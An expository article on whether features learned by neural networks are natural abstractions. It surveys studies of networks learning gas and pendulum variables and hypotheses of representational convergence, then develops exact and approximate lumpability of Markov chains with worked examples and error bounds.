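# Testing whether learned abstractions are natural: lumpability, causal states and renormalisation

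## Learned features, coarse descriptions and the claim that learners agree

A coarse description of a system keeps a few quantities and drops the rest. For example, one can describe a box of gas by the position and velocity of every molecule or by its pressure and temperature, and for most purposes those two numbers serve as well as the full list. Neural networks also make coarse descriptions. A network that takes in video reduces each clip to a much shorter list of internal quantities, called features, and computes its answer from them. Pressure and temperature seem to be properties of the gas itself, but it is much less clear when a network's features are properties of what the video shows and when they merely suit the task the network was given.

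In *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025) trained a neural network to pick the later of two clips from the same run of a simulated gas. The gas had 500 to 2,000 particles in an insulated two-dimensional box, and in each run a piston compressed it to half its volume and let it expand again three times. (With 1,000 particles, the full description takes 4,000 numbers.) The clips were five frames long and came from 448 runs. The network computed a single number, or score, for each clip and chose the clip with the higher score. It was right about 95% of the time on runs it had not seen. For any fixed number of particles, the score was a linear function of the gas's thermodynamic entropy, which depends only on the energy and the volume per particle. Clips with their particles in quite different places got almost exactly the same score if their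 runs had started with the same energy, volume and particle number.

That result is impressive, but it depends heavily on the task. The entropy of an insulated gas never falls, so a number that rises with entropy is just what the network needs to tell later states from earlier ones. That number is not enough for other purposes, such as determining the pressure, because slowly compressing the gas raises its pressure but hardly changes its entropy.

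A colour video frame of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, but the state of a pendulum takes only two, the angle of the arm and its angular velocity. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the next frames of such videos, estimated from the networks' internal activity how many variables each system needed, and then compressed the activity to that many. For a double pendulum, which has four, the estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Two of the learned variables roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations and found no match, although the predictions were good. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*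 (2024) reports that the learned variables traced out a disorganised state space unless the training also imposed smoothness, which is the researchers' preference and not obviously a property of the pendulum.

A feature is convenient if it helps with the task at hand. Calling it natural claims something more, and one way to make that claim precise is to look at how the feature changes over time. A coarse description is dynamically self-contained if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detail would. Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as another possible pair of variables for the pendulum. Both energies are the same whether the arm is swinging up or down through a given angle, so their present values don't show whether the potential energy is about to rise or fall, while the angle and velocity do. One earlier reading of the energies normally removes the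 ambiguity.

### Processes, partitions and information

Two molecules in a box can illustrate the terms. Each molecule is in the left half (L) or the right half (R), and at every tick a randomly chosen molecule crosses to the other half. LR means the first molecule is on the left and the second is on the right.

The sequence of arrangements X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on is a *stochastic process*: a series of random quantities in time, with probabilities for how the whole series may go. It is also a *Markov chain*, because the probabilities for the next arrangement depend on the present one and on nothing earlier. Cards dealt from a pack do not form a Markov chain, since the chance that the next card is an ace depends on every card already on the table. The *transition matrix* of a Markov chain has a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and every row adds up to 1. For the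 box it looks like this:

| From / to | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| RL | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| RR | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The *micro process* X is the system in full detail. A *feature map* f sends each detailed state to a coarser value, such as the number of molecules on the left, and the resulting sequence Z_t = f(X_t) is the *macro process*. Counting the molecules on the left groups the four arrangements into a *partition* with three blocks, {LL}, {LR, RL} and {RR}. Counting the molecules on the right gives different numbers but the same partition, so any claim that a feature set is unique must allow for such relabelling.

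In information theory, *entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity is. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) and measured in bits. (The thermodynamic entropy of the gas is related, but from here on the word has its information-theory sense.) If all four arrangements start out equally likely, they stay that way, and X has an entropy of 2 bits. The count on the left is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The feature map loses half a bit on average, because the count doesn't show which molecule is on which side when they are on different sides.

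*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. Each arrangement of the box has two equally likely successors, so knowing the present arrangement cuts the uncertainty about the next one from 2 bits to 1. The mutual information between them is therefore 1 bit.

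*Conditional mutual information*, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Suppose an observer knows the count on the left and wants to predict the next count. If the count is 1, the next is 0 or 2 with equal probability, whichever molecule is on the left. If the count is 0 or 2, the next is certain to be 1. Knowing the full arrangement X_t therefore doesn't improve a prediction made from the count Z_t, so I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) = 0.

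A cruder feature does worse. Let W be 1 when the left half is empty and 0 otherwise. When W is 0, the arrangement could be LL, LR or RL. From LL the left half cannot be empty at the next tick, and from the other two it will be empty with probability 1/2. An observer who knows only that W is 0 must therefore give a probability of 1/3, while one who sees the molecules can give 0 or 1/2, depending on the arrangement. On average, seeing the molecules adds about 0.19 bits of information per tick about the next value of W. This advantage disappears if the observer remembers past values of W and has once seen the left half empty. The count goes up or down by one at every tick, so the observer can keep track of whether it is odd or even, and combining this with W gives the count itself. The result of a test of self-containment can therefore depend on whether the test uses only a feature's present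 value or its whole past.

The last term is the *sufficient statistic*. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed ten times and lands heads three times, there are 120 possible orders, all equally likely whatever the bias. The order therefore carries no information about the bias, and the number of heads is sufficient for it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* summarises this as "Know T, can forget X", where X is the data and T is the statistic. The idea extends from an unknown bias to any random target Y. A feature T of X is sufficient for Y when I(X;Y|T) = 0. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) treats learned features in this way, as statistics that may discard whatever in X has no bearing on Y. Whether a feature is sufficient depends on the target. The gas network needed a number that was sufficient for putting two clips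 in order, whereas a self-contained description has to be sufficient for its own future.

### Three claims of convergence

Several researchers have proposed that different learners learn much the same features. Their proposals are about different things, although they sound alike and people sometimes treat them as the same.

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in the 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It says that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system; that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use; and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. His example is also a gas, in the form of balls bouncing elastically in a box. The energy, the volume and the number of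 balls stay fixed, while chaos wipes out everything else about where the balls were and how they moved. The prediction is that if one trains quite different learners on a simulated world with known abstractions, those abstractions will turn up inside all of them. Wentworth does not think that good performance alone guarantees this. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview from 2022, he points out that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally. He expects the shared structure to come from other pressures, such as selection for strategies that still work when the data change a little. (Natural latents, a later and more exact version of the idea, are hidden variables that make the parts of a system independent and that an observer can recover with any one part missing.)

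The universality hypothesis comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a scalar function of the input, often the activity of a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their best example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular orientation, which they found in four families of image-recognition networks. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. Olah and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. They also warn that correlation between neurons is weak evidence that they detect the same feature, since a detector for fur and a detector for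 dog bodies tend to fire on the same pictures.

The third claim is about the geometry of whole representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a network by its kernel, K(x_i, x_j) = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩, the inner product of the feature vectors for two inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them. The paper proposes that the kernels of different networks, even those for images and those for text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, larger and more capable models should agree more. The paper reports such a trend, though agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

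Huh and colleagues also propose a candidate for what learned representations converge to. In an idealised world of discrete events, where every sensor captures everything about an event, a learner trained to tell which observations occur close together in time will arrive at a kernel equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information, log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]. This measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Photographs and sentences about the same events would therefore give the same kernel. The argument strictly requires sensors that lose no information, but real sensors lose some. For example, Huh and colleagues note that an image can't easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

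Researchers disagree about how much this hypothesis claims about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates a modest reading, on which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a stronger one, on which they are recovering the structure of reality, and argues that the stronger reading is not yet justified. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have studied the hypothesis on static images and text but have largely not explored whether it extends to changes of state under an agent's actions, a gap that matters for any question about dynamics.

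Suppose two networks learn from the same gas videos. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that both will represent energy, volume and particle number somewhere. Universality predicts that both will have similar detectors wired up in similar ways, whether or not those detectors relate to the gas laws. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that both will represent the same pairs of clips as similar. Either of the last two predictions can hold while the other fails. If one network has features a and b, and the other has (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2, the inner products between clips are identical, so the kernels match perfectly although no single feature does. If both networks have a and b but one scales a up a hundredfold, every feature has a counterpart, but the kernels can differ on which clips are close.

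### Self-contained, unique, learned

None of these claims involves self-containment. To infer that learners' features are natural from the fact that the learners agree, or the reverse, we must answer three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Whether the feature set is self-contained depends on the system and the feature map, not on the learner. For the two molecules, we can check this by hand from the transition matrix. In a realistic system, the feature set will rarely be exactly self-contained, so we need a way to measure how close it comes.

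Two descriptions always pass the test. One keeps every detail. The other sends every state to the same value, so it predicts its own future perfectly but carries no information about the state. The interesting candidates lie in between, and there may be several. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one, and added that alignment becomes much easier only if the unique version is true. Uniqueness is tricky to judge from experiments because descriptions that look different may be relabellings of each other. Columbia Engineering took the different sets of variables found for the double pendulum as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. But if each set of four variables fixes the state of the pendulum, then either set can be computed from the other and both induce the same partition,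 whereas an alternative physics, in any deep sense, would need a different partition.

Whether learners find such a description depends on their training data, task and architecture, and on how much computation each feature takes. Even if a description is self-contained and unique, learners could still miss it if their task didn't require it. The gas network, for example, learned only one number, which was all its task needed, although describing the gas takes two. Learners could also agree on features that are not self-contained because they trained on the same photographs.

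## Exact lumpability: when grouping states keeps a system predictable from the groups

Self-containment is easiest to check when the micro process is a Markov chain with a known transition matrix. A feature map sorts the states into blocks, and we can ask whether the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain. Usually it is not, because the current block does not determine the exact state. Earlier blocks often help narrow down the state, so the best prediction of the next block depends on the history. If the blocks do form a Markov chain, the original chain is *lumpable* with respect to that partition. The term comes from the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell, whose textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) also gives the standard test.

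### The Kemeny–Snell condition

For a state x and a block B, let P(x, B) be the total probability of moving from x to any of the states in B. The Kemeny–Snell condition is that any two states x and x′ in the same block have P(x, B) = P(x′, B) for every block B. Here is a chain with three states:

| From / to | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

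The blocks {a, b} and {c} satisfy the condition. The probability of moving to c is 0.2 from both a and b, so the probability of staying in {a, b} is 0.8 from either. The block {c} has only one state, so there is nothing to compare. The blocks therefore form a chain of their own, in which {a, b} leads to itself with probability 0.8 and to {c} with probability 0.2, while {c} leads to {a, b} with probability 0.6 and to itself with probability 0.4. The states a and b still behave differently, since the system stays at a with probability 0.5 and at b with probability 0.7, but this difference does not affect when the system reaches c.

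The proof that the condition is enough takes a few lines. Let Q(A, B) be the value of P(x, B) that all the states x in block A share. Suppose an observer has recorded every block so far and the present one is A. The record may make some states in A likelier than others, so give each state x in A a weight w(x), with the weights adding up to 1. Once we know the present state of a Markov chain, its past no longer matters, so the probability that B comes next is

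Σ w(x) P(x, B) = Q(A, B) Σ w(x) = Q(A, B).

The weights drop out of the prediction. The earlier record and the starting distribution could only have affected the prediction through the weights, so neither makes any difference. Conversely, if P(x, B) and P(x′, B) differ for two states x and x′ in the same block, then a system that starts at x and one that starts at x′ have different chances of being in B at the next tick, and no single set of block-to-block probabilities fits both.

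Watanabe and Wolfer (2024), in *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices*, give the condition in a matrix form that a computer can check directly. Let K be a table with a row for each state and a column for each block, holding a 1 where the state belongs to the block and a 0 elsewhere. The product PK lists every state's total probability of moving to every block. In the example its rows are (0.8, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The condition is

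K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ PK = PK,

where the factor in front of PK replaces each row by the average of the rows in its block. If averaging changes nothing, the rows within each block were already equal.

The same chain passes the test with another partition. Both a and c lead to b with probability 0.3, so {a, c} and {b} also form a chain, in which each block leads to itself with probability 0.7. The remaining pairing, {b, c}, fails because b leads to a with probability 0.1 and c does so with probability 0.3. Even a three-state chain can therefore have two equally self-contained descriptions, one for someone who only watches for c and one for someone who only watches for b, and neither description determines the other.

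### Molecules in two chambers

The box with two molecules is a small case of the Ehrenfest model, a textbook model of diffusion. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this model as an example. The model has n molecules in two connected chambers. At every tick, a randomly chosen molecule crosses to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays put. The two-molecule box has n = 2 and q = 1.

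The micro state records which chamber each molecule is in. The macro state is z, the number of molecules in the first chamber. Of the n possible draws, z pick a molecule from the first chamber, whichever molecules are in it. The count therefore falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and stays the same with probability 1 − q. These probabilities are the same for every arrangement with the same z, so the Kemeny–Snell condition holds.

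Rosas and colleagues simulated 40 molecules, which have about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements but only 41 possible counts. About 138 billion of those arrangements have 20 molecules on each side. As in the two-molecule box, tracking individual molecules does not improve predictions of the count. The count drifts towards an even split: with 30 molecules in the first chamber, it is three times as likely to fall as to rise. Rosas and colleagues point out that setting the present count also gives as much control over future counts as choosing where each molecule goes.

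Other descriptions of this system are lumpable too, so lumpability alone does not make the count *the* natural one. The position of any one molecule is lumpable because that molecule changes chambers with probability q/n at every tick, wherever the others are. Whether the count is odd or even is also lumpable, because it changes with probability q at every tick. The four arrangements of the two-molecule box can be partitioned in 15 ways, and seven of these partitions are lumpable, including the two trivial ones that keep all the information or none.

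The count is lumpable because the molecules are interchangeable. Suppose that one of the two molecules in the box is heavy and crosses only half the time when it is drawn. If one molecule is on the left, the chance that the left half will be empty at the next tick is 1/4 if that molecule is heavy and 1/2 if it is light, so the count is no longer lumpable. In a larger gas with many molecules of each kind, one would have to count the heavy and light ones separately.

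Interchangeable parts also make exact lumping useful in practice. Rosas and colleagues describe simulations of refugees who move between places at random, with probabilities that depend on the places and the routes. Under certain conditions, the numbers of people at each place form a Markov chain, so a program can update these numbers without tracking each person. Its running time depends mainly on the number of places and only weakly on the number of people.

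### Strong and weak lumpability

The Kemeny–Snell condition makes the blocks a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities from every starting distribution, which is *strong* lumpability. A chain is *weakly* lumpable if the blocks form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The difference may look like a technicality, but an example in Rosas and colleagues' paper shows how much it matters:

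| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let A be the block {1, 2} and B the block {3, 4}. State 1 is always followed by a state in A, and state 2 by a state in B, so the Kemeny–Snell condition fails by the largest possible margin. But if all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks has the same distribution as a series of fair coin tosses. Even a complete record of past blocks then does not help predict the next one, although the current micro state determines it.

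This chain can be read as a series of tosses of a coin with sides A and B, where the micro state holds the present toss and the next one. State 1 is A then A, state 2 is A then B, state 3 is B then A and state 4 is B then B. At each step, the next toss becomes the present one and a new toss is made to follow it. The feature map keeps the present toss and discards the next one, which is already settled.

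If the system starts in state 1, the second block is always A, and the blocks behave like fair coin tosses only after that. The coin-like behaviour therefore depends on the starting distribution. The natural one to check is the equal distribution over the four states, which is *stationary*, meaning that one tick of the chain leaves it unchanged. Peng (1996) restates a theorem of Kemeny and Snell's for *irreducible* chains, which can get from any state to any other. If such a chain is weakly lumpable, its blocks form a Markov chain when it starts from the stationary distribution, and every starting distribution for which they do so gives the same block-to-block probabilities.

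Entropy provides a test for both kinds of lumpability. Write X for the present state, Z for the present block and Z′ for the next block. In a stationary chain,

H(Z′|Z) ≥ H(Z′|whole macro past) ≥ H(Z′|X),

because the macro past includes the present block, and the macro past adds nothing to X. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, proved that the partition is strongly lumpable exactly when H(Z′|Z) = H(Z′|X), and weakly lumpable exactly when H(Z′|Z) = H(Z′|whole macro past). They assume that the chain is stationary, irreducible and *aperiodic*, which rules out chains that can return to a state only after, say, an even number of ticks. Blöchl, Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation*, credit Pfante and colleagues with an entropy test for strong lumpability as well.

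A test on the stationary chain can settle what happens from every start because an irreducible chain visits all of its states, so each has a positive stationary probability. If two states in one block had different chances of moving to some other block, knowing which of them the system was in would reduce the average uncertainty, and the entropies would differ. The assumptions matter because a state with stationary probability zero could violate the Kemeny–Snell condition without affecting the entropies.

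These are the three entropies, in bits, for the three-state chain, the coin and the cruder feature of the two-molecule box, which records only whether the left half is empty:

| Chain and feature | H(Z′\|Z) | H(Z′\|whole macro past) | H(Z′\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, {a, b} and {c} | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Coin, {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Box, left half empty or not | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

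(The box alternates between odd and even counts, so it is not aperiodic and the theorem does not cover it, but the inequalities still hold.)

Self-containment requires the last two columns to agree. The three-state chain meets this requirement, and Rosas and colleagues prove that strong lumpability always guarantees it, however far ahead one predicts. The box's feature is not lumpable, because an observer needs to remember its past, but it also meets the requirement. The coin's blocks are a Markov chain and still fail. A researcher who had only a long record of the blocks would see an ideal fair coin and no sign that anything was missing. Showing that a network's features are Markov is therefore not enough to show that they are self-contained. That also requires comparing them with the micro state.

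Rosas and colleagues note that a small departure from the stationary distribution can destroy weak lumpability, whereas strong lumpability depends only on the transition probabilities. For example, an experimenter who put the coin chain into state 1 would always see A at the next tick, although the block-to-block probabilities give A a chance of only one half.

### Finding the partition from what must be predicted

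*Partition refinement* constructs a lumpable partition from what the description must predict, rather than testing a partition we already have. The starting partition, or target, separates only those states that the description has to tell apart. The procedure then looks for a block whose states differ in their total probability of moving to some block, and splits it into groups of states with the same probability. It repeats this until no block needs splitting. A chain with n states can't have more than n blocks, so the procedure always ends, and when it does the Kemeny–Snell condition holds.

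Consider a machine with four states. States 1 and 2 are two ways of running normally, state 3 is overheating and state 4 is a breakdown.

| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

To predict only breakdowns, we start with the partition {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The probability of moving to 4 is 0 from states 1 and 2 but 0.5 from state 3, so state 3 must have its own block, which gives {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. States 1 and 2 both lead to {1, 2} with probability 0.8, to {3} with probability 0.2 and to {4} with probability 0, so no further split is necessary. Predicting breakdowns therefore requires knowing about overheating, even though it was not part of the target, but the two normal running states can stay merged.

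The result is the unique coarsest lumpable partition that preserves the target. If L is any lumpable partition that keeps the target's blocks apart, each block of L lies inside a block of the target, which is where the procedure starts. As long as the blocks of L lie inside the current blocks, each current block is a union of blocks of L. Two states in the same block of L have equal probabilities of moving to each block of L, and therefore to any union of those blocks. The procedure never separates the two states, so the blocks of L still lie inside the current blocks after every split. L is therefore either the same as the final partition or finer, whatever the order of the splits.

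This is a uniqueness theorem, but the unique partition depends on the target. In the machine, states 3 and 4 each move to {1, 2} with probability 0.5, so the partition {1, 2} and {3, 4} is also lumpable. It is coarser than the one we found, and it would be enough to predict only whether the machine was running normally. It does not preserve the original target, because it merges overheating with breakdown. With no target, the procedure starts from a single block and stops immediately, because every state stays in that block with probability 1. In the chain with states a, b and c, predicting c gives {a, b} and {c}, predicting b gives {a, c} and {b}, and predicting a requires keeping all three states separate. Two learners that start from different targets can therefore both follow the procedure correctly and end with different features.

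In *Simple O(m logn) Time Markov Chain Lumping*, Valmari and Franceschinis (2010) give a fast lumping algorithm, whose running time grows roughly as m log n for a chain with n states and m transitions. They credit Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders with a more complicated algorithm from 2003 with the same bound. In a set of slides, Thorsten Wißmann groups these methods with Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm for deterministic automata (machines that change state according to the symbols they read) and Paige and Tarjan's 1987 algorithm for transition systems without probabilities. *Reasoning About Proportional Lumpability* proves the uniqueness result under a looser condition, for chains that become lumpable once their transition rates are multiplied by suitable factors.

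Computer scientists also reached the Kemeny–Snell condition by asking which states behave alike for anyone who interacts with a system. Larsen and Skou defined a *probabilistic bisimulation* as a grouping in which, for every action a user can take, any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. An ordinary Markov chain offers no choice of action, so the definition reduces to lumpability.

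Actions can make the condition harder to meet, so a description that is self-contained for a passive observer may be inadequate for someone who can intervene. Suppose an experimenter can widen or narrow the opening between the Ehrenfest chambers, which changes q. The count of molecules passes the test at either width. But if the experimenter also has a button that moves molecule number 1 to the other chamber, the count alone no longer passes, because pressing the button raises or lowers it depending on where that molecule is. Partition refinement would split the blocks by the position of molecule 1, which for 40 molecules gives 80 blocks instead of 41.

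### Why exact lumpability is rare

A partition of n states into k blocks is strongly lumpable only if (n − k)(k − 1) equations hold. Within each block, every other state must have the same probability as the first of moving to each of k − 1 blocks, and the probabilities for the remaining block then match because they add up to 1. For the three-state chain with blocks {a, b} and {c}, the only equation is that a and b have the same probability of moving to c. Grouping 1,000 states into 10 blocks requires 8,910 equations to hold. When the entries of the transition matrix are free to vary, even one such equation has probability zero of holding by chance. A finite chain has only finitely many partitions, so a matrix chosen at random will almost certainly have no lumpable partition except the two trivial ones.

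Lumpable chains remain rare even if we require only weak lumpability or allow some memory. According to Geiger and Temmel, Gurvits and Ledoux proved in *Markov property for a function of a Markov chain* (2005) that lumpable chains are *nowhere dense*, including chains whose blocks depend on a fixed number of earlier blocks. This means that every region of possible transition matrices, however small, contains a smaller region with no lumpable chains. Rosas and colleagues call lumpability "the exception and not the rule".

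Exact lumpability need not be rare in nature, because real transition matrices are not drawn at random. The equations for the Ehrenfest count all hold for the same physical reason, which is that the molecules are alike. When a partition of a large system passes the test exactly, coincidence is unlikely, and it makes sense to look for a symmetry or some other rule that forces the probabilities to match. But a small irregularity can easily break such a rule, as the heavy molecule shows, and probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly even when the true ones do. A trained network will therefore almost always fail the exact test, so it is more useful to measure the size of the mismatch.

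## Approximate lumpability: measuring how far a grouping is from closed

A small change to the three-state chain of the previous section is enough to break the Kemeny–Snell condition. In this version, state b moves to c slightly more often:

| From / to | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the blocks {a, b} and {c}, the probability of moving to c is 0.2 from a and 0.3 from b, so no single probability is right for the whole block {a, b}, but 0.25 is within 0.05 of both. The *lumpability defect* is the size of this mismatch. There are several ways to measure it, and they don't always agree.

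### Three measures of the defect

The simplest measure is the largest row difference. For every pair of states x and x′ in the same block and every block B, we compute |P(x, B) − P(x′, B)| and take the largest value. Here it is 0.1, whereas it would be 0 if the partition were exactly lumpable.

A second measure compares the full chain with a particular reduced chain. Let C be the block-membership table (the previous section's K) and let q be a transition matrix for the blocks. The partition is lumpable exactly when some q satisfies PC = Cq. When none does, each row of PC − Cq lists the errors that q makes for one state. If q gives {a, b} the average of its two rows, the errors are:

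| State | PC | Cq | PC − Cq |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.05, −0.05 |
| b | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.05, 0.05 |
| c | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

A norm turns this table into one number. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. The largest row sum of absolute values is also 0.1, although the two norms usually differ. In *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, Timár, Ward and Simon (2026) use the continuous-time version of this discrepancy for processes on networks, such as epidemics. They note that averaging the states of each block equally minimises the Frobenius norm over all choices of q.

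The third measure is the one-step information gap, H(Z′|Z) − H(Z′|X). This is the conditional mutual information I(X; Z′|Z). In the long run, the chain spends 15/56 of its time in a, 24/56 in b and 17/56 in c. When it is in {a, b}, it is therefore in a with probability 15/39 and in b with probability 24/39, and it moves to c with probability (15 × 0.2 + 24 × 0.3)/39 ≈ 0.262. Write h(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p. State c is alone in its block and contributes nothing, so the gap is

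(39/56) × [h(0.262) − (15/39) h(0.2) − (24/39) h(0.3)] ≈ 0.696 × (0.8291 − 0.8200) ≈ 0.006 bits.

The row difference and the information gap can rank partitions differently. Suppose a block has two equally common states. If their chances of leaving the block are 0 and 0.1, knowing the exact state gives 0.052 bits of extra information about whether the chain will leave. If the chances are 0.45 and 0.55, it gives only 0.007 bits. The row difference is 0.1 in both cases. The information gap also gives little weight to states that the chain rarely visits, while the row difference gives them full weight. Both measures assume an observer with no memory. Memory can close the gap, as it did for the feature that recorded whether the left half of the box was empty.

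### How errors build up

If we use the reduced chain to predict many ticks ahead, the error at each tick has two parts. The first is the error carried over from the previous tick, which the reduced chain cannot enlarge because it only moves probability around. The second is a new error, no bigger than the largest absolute row sum of PC − Cq. After k ticks, the absolute errors in the block probabilities therefore sum to at most k times that row sum, or 0.1k in the example.

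The true errors are much smaller. This table gives the probability of being in c for a system that starts in b. One reduced chain averages a and b equally, and the other weights them by how often the full chain visits them:

| Ticks | Full chain | Equal weights | Long-run weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.298 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.304 |
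| Long run | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.304 |

After one tick, the equal-weights chain is wrong by 0.05 for each of the two blocks, a total of 0.1, which equals the bound. After five ticks the bound has grown to 0.5, but the total error has fallen to about 0.02. After 20 ticks the bound reaches 2, which is the most that any two probability distributions can differ on this scale, so from then on it doesn't limit the error.

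Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, proved a bound of the same form for a harder problem, which is to recover the probability of every micro state from the reduced chain. They use a table A that divides each block's probability among its states in fixed shares. If Π is the reduced chain, the error after k ticks is at most

initial error + k × ‖ΠA − AP‖,

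where the norm is again the largest row sum. ΠA moves the blocks first and then divides their probability among the states, AP does these in the opposite order, and the defect is the difference between the results. A sharper version of the bound counts each block's contribution only in proportion to the probability of being in that block at each tick. Michel and Siegle also proved that some starting distribution always makes the error after one tick equal to the bound, so no general improvement is possible for a single tick.

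This defect is easy to confuse with PC − Cq, but either can be zero when the other is not. The exactly lumpable chain from the previous section has a Michel–Siegle defect of 0.2 with equal shares, and no other shares bring it to zero, because the block probabilities don't determine how often the system is in a rather than b. The coin chain has a defect of zero with equal shares, even though its blocks are not self-contained. A small Michel–Siegle defect therefore means that the reduced chain gives good probabilities from a suitable start, not that the description is self-contained.

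Michel and Siegle tried several algorithms on standard models, but they compared these bounds only with each other and not with the true errors, so their tests don't establish how tight the bounds are in practice. Their most successful algorithm on these models groups states whose *incoming* probabilities are similar to within a tolerance that the user sets (the Kemeny–Snell condition concerns outgoing probabilities). The resulting defect can be bounded in advance from the tolerance alone, but this bound was extremely loose. For a model of three mobile devices that share a network, the bound was 947.1 and the actual defect was 0.057.

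The network model has 842 states, which reduce exactly to 234 groups because the devices are interchangeable. Michel and Siegle had also found a grouping into 123 with a defect of 0.0019 per tick, for which the simple bound becomes useless after about 1,050 ticks. Sonnentag, Michel and Siegle (2025), in *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains*, later measured true errors after 10,000 and 1,000,000 ticks. Groupings became usable at about 130 groups, except after 10,000 ticks from random starting distributions. The bound therefore seems far too pessimistic for this model.

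Michel and Siegle's algorithm reduced a model of gene expression from 43,957 states to 30,476 groups with a defect of 0.006. That defect sounds small, but Sonnentag and colleagues found no usable grouping short of keeping every state. The same happened with a predator-prey model. A small error per tick can evidently make a grouping unusable over 10,000 ticks, and we can't tell from the bound alone whether it will.

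### Why mixing can keep errors bounded

The simple bound grows forever because it assumes that errors never fade, though in most chains they do. Wherever the example chain starts, its distribution soon settles to the stationary one, so an error made at tick 1 hardly matters by tick 10. The last column of the table above settles to the correct value because long-run weights give the reduced chain the right stationary distribution. Equal weights, which minimise the Frobenius norm, leave a permanent error of about 0.01. The grouping with the smallest one-tick discrepancy is therefore not always the best for long predictions.

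Andrieux (2011), in *Bounding the Coarse Graining Error in Hidden Markov Dynamics*, used the long-run weights to derive bounds that hold at all times. Let σ₂ be the largest fraction of a departure from the stationary distribution that can survive one tick, in a norm that takes account of how common each state is. (Technically, it is the second-largest singular value of a rescaled transition matrix.) Let δ be the one-tick discrepancy in the same norm. After n ticks, the discrepancy is at most

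δ n σ₂ⁿ⁻¹ and also at most 2σ₂ⁿ.

If σ₂ is 0.9, the first bound rises to about 3.9δ around the tenth tick and then falls towards zero. Errors accumulate at first, but eventually the old ones decay faster than new ones are added. In the three-state example, σ₂ is about 0.38, and the second bound falls from 0.76 after one tick to 0.016 after five.

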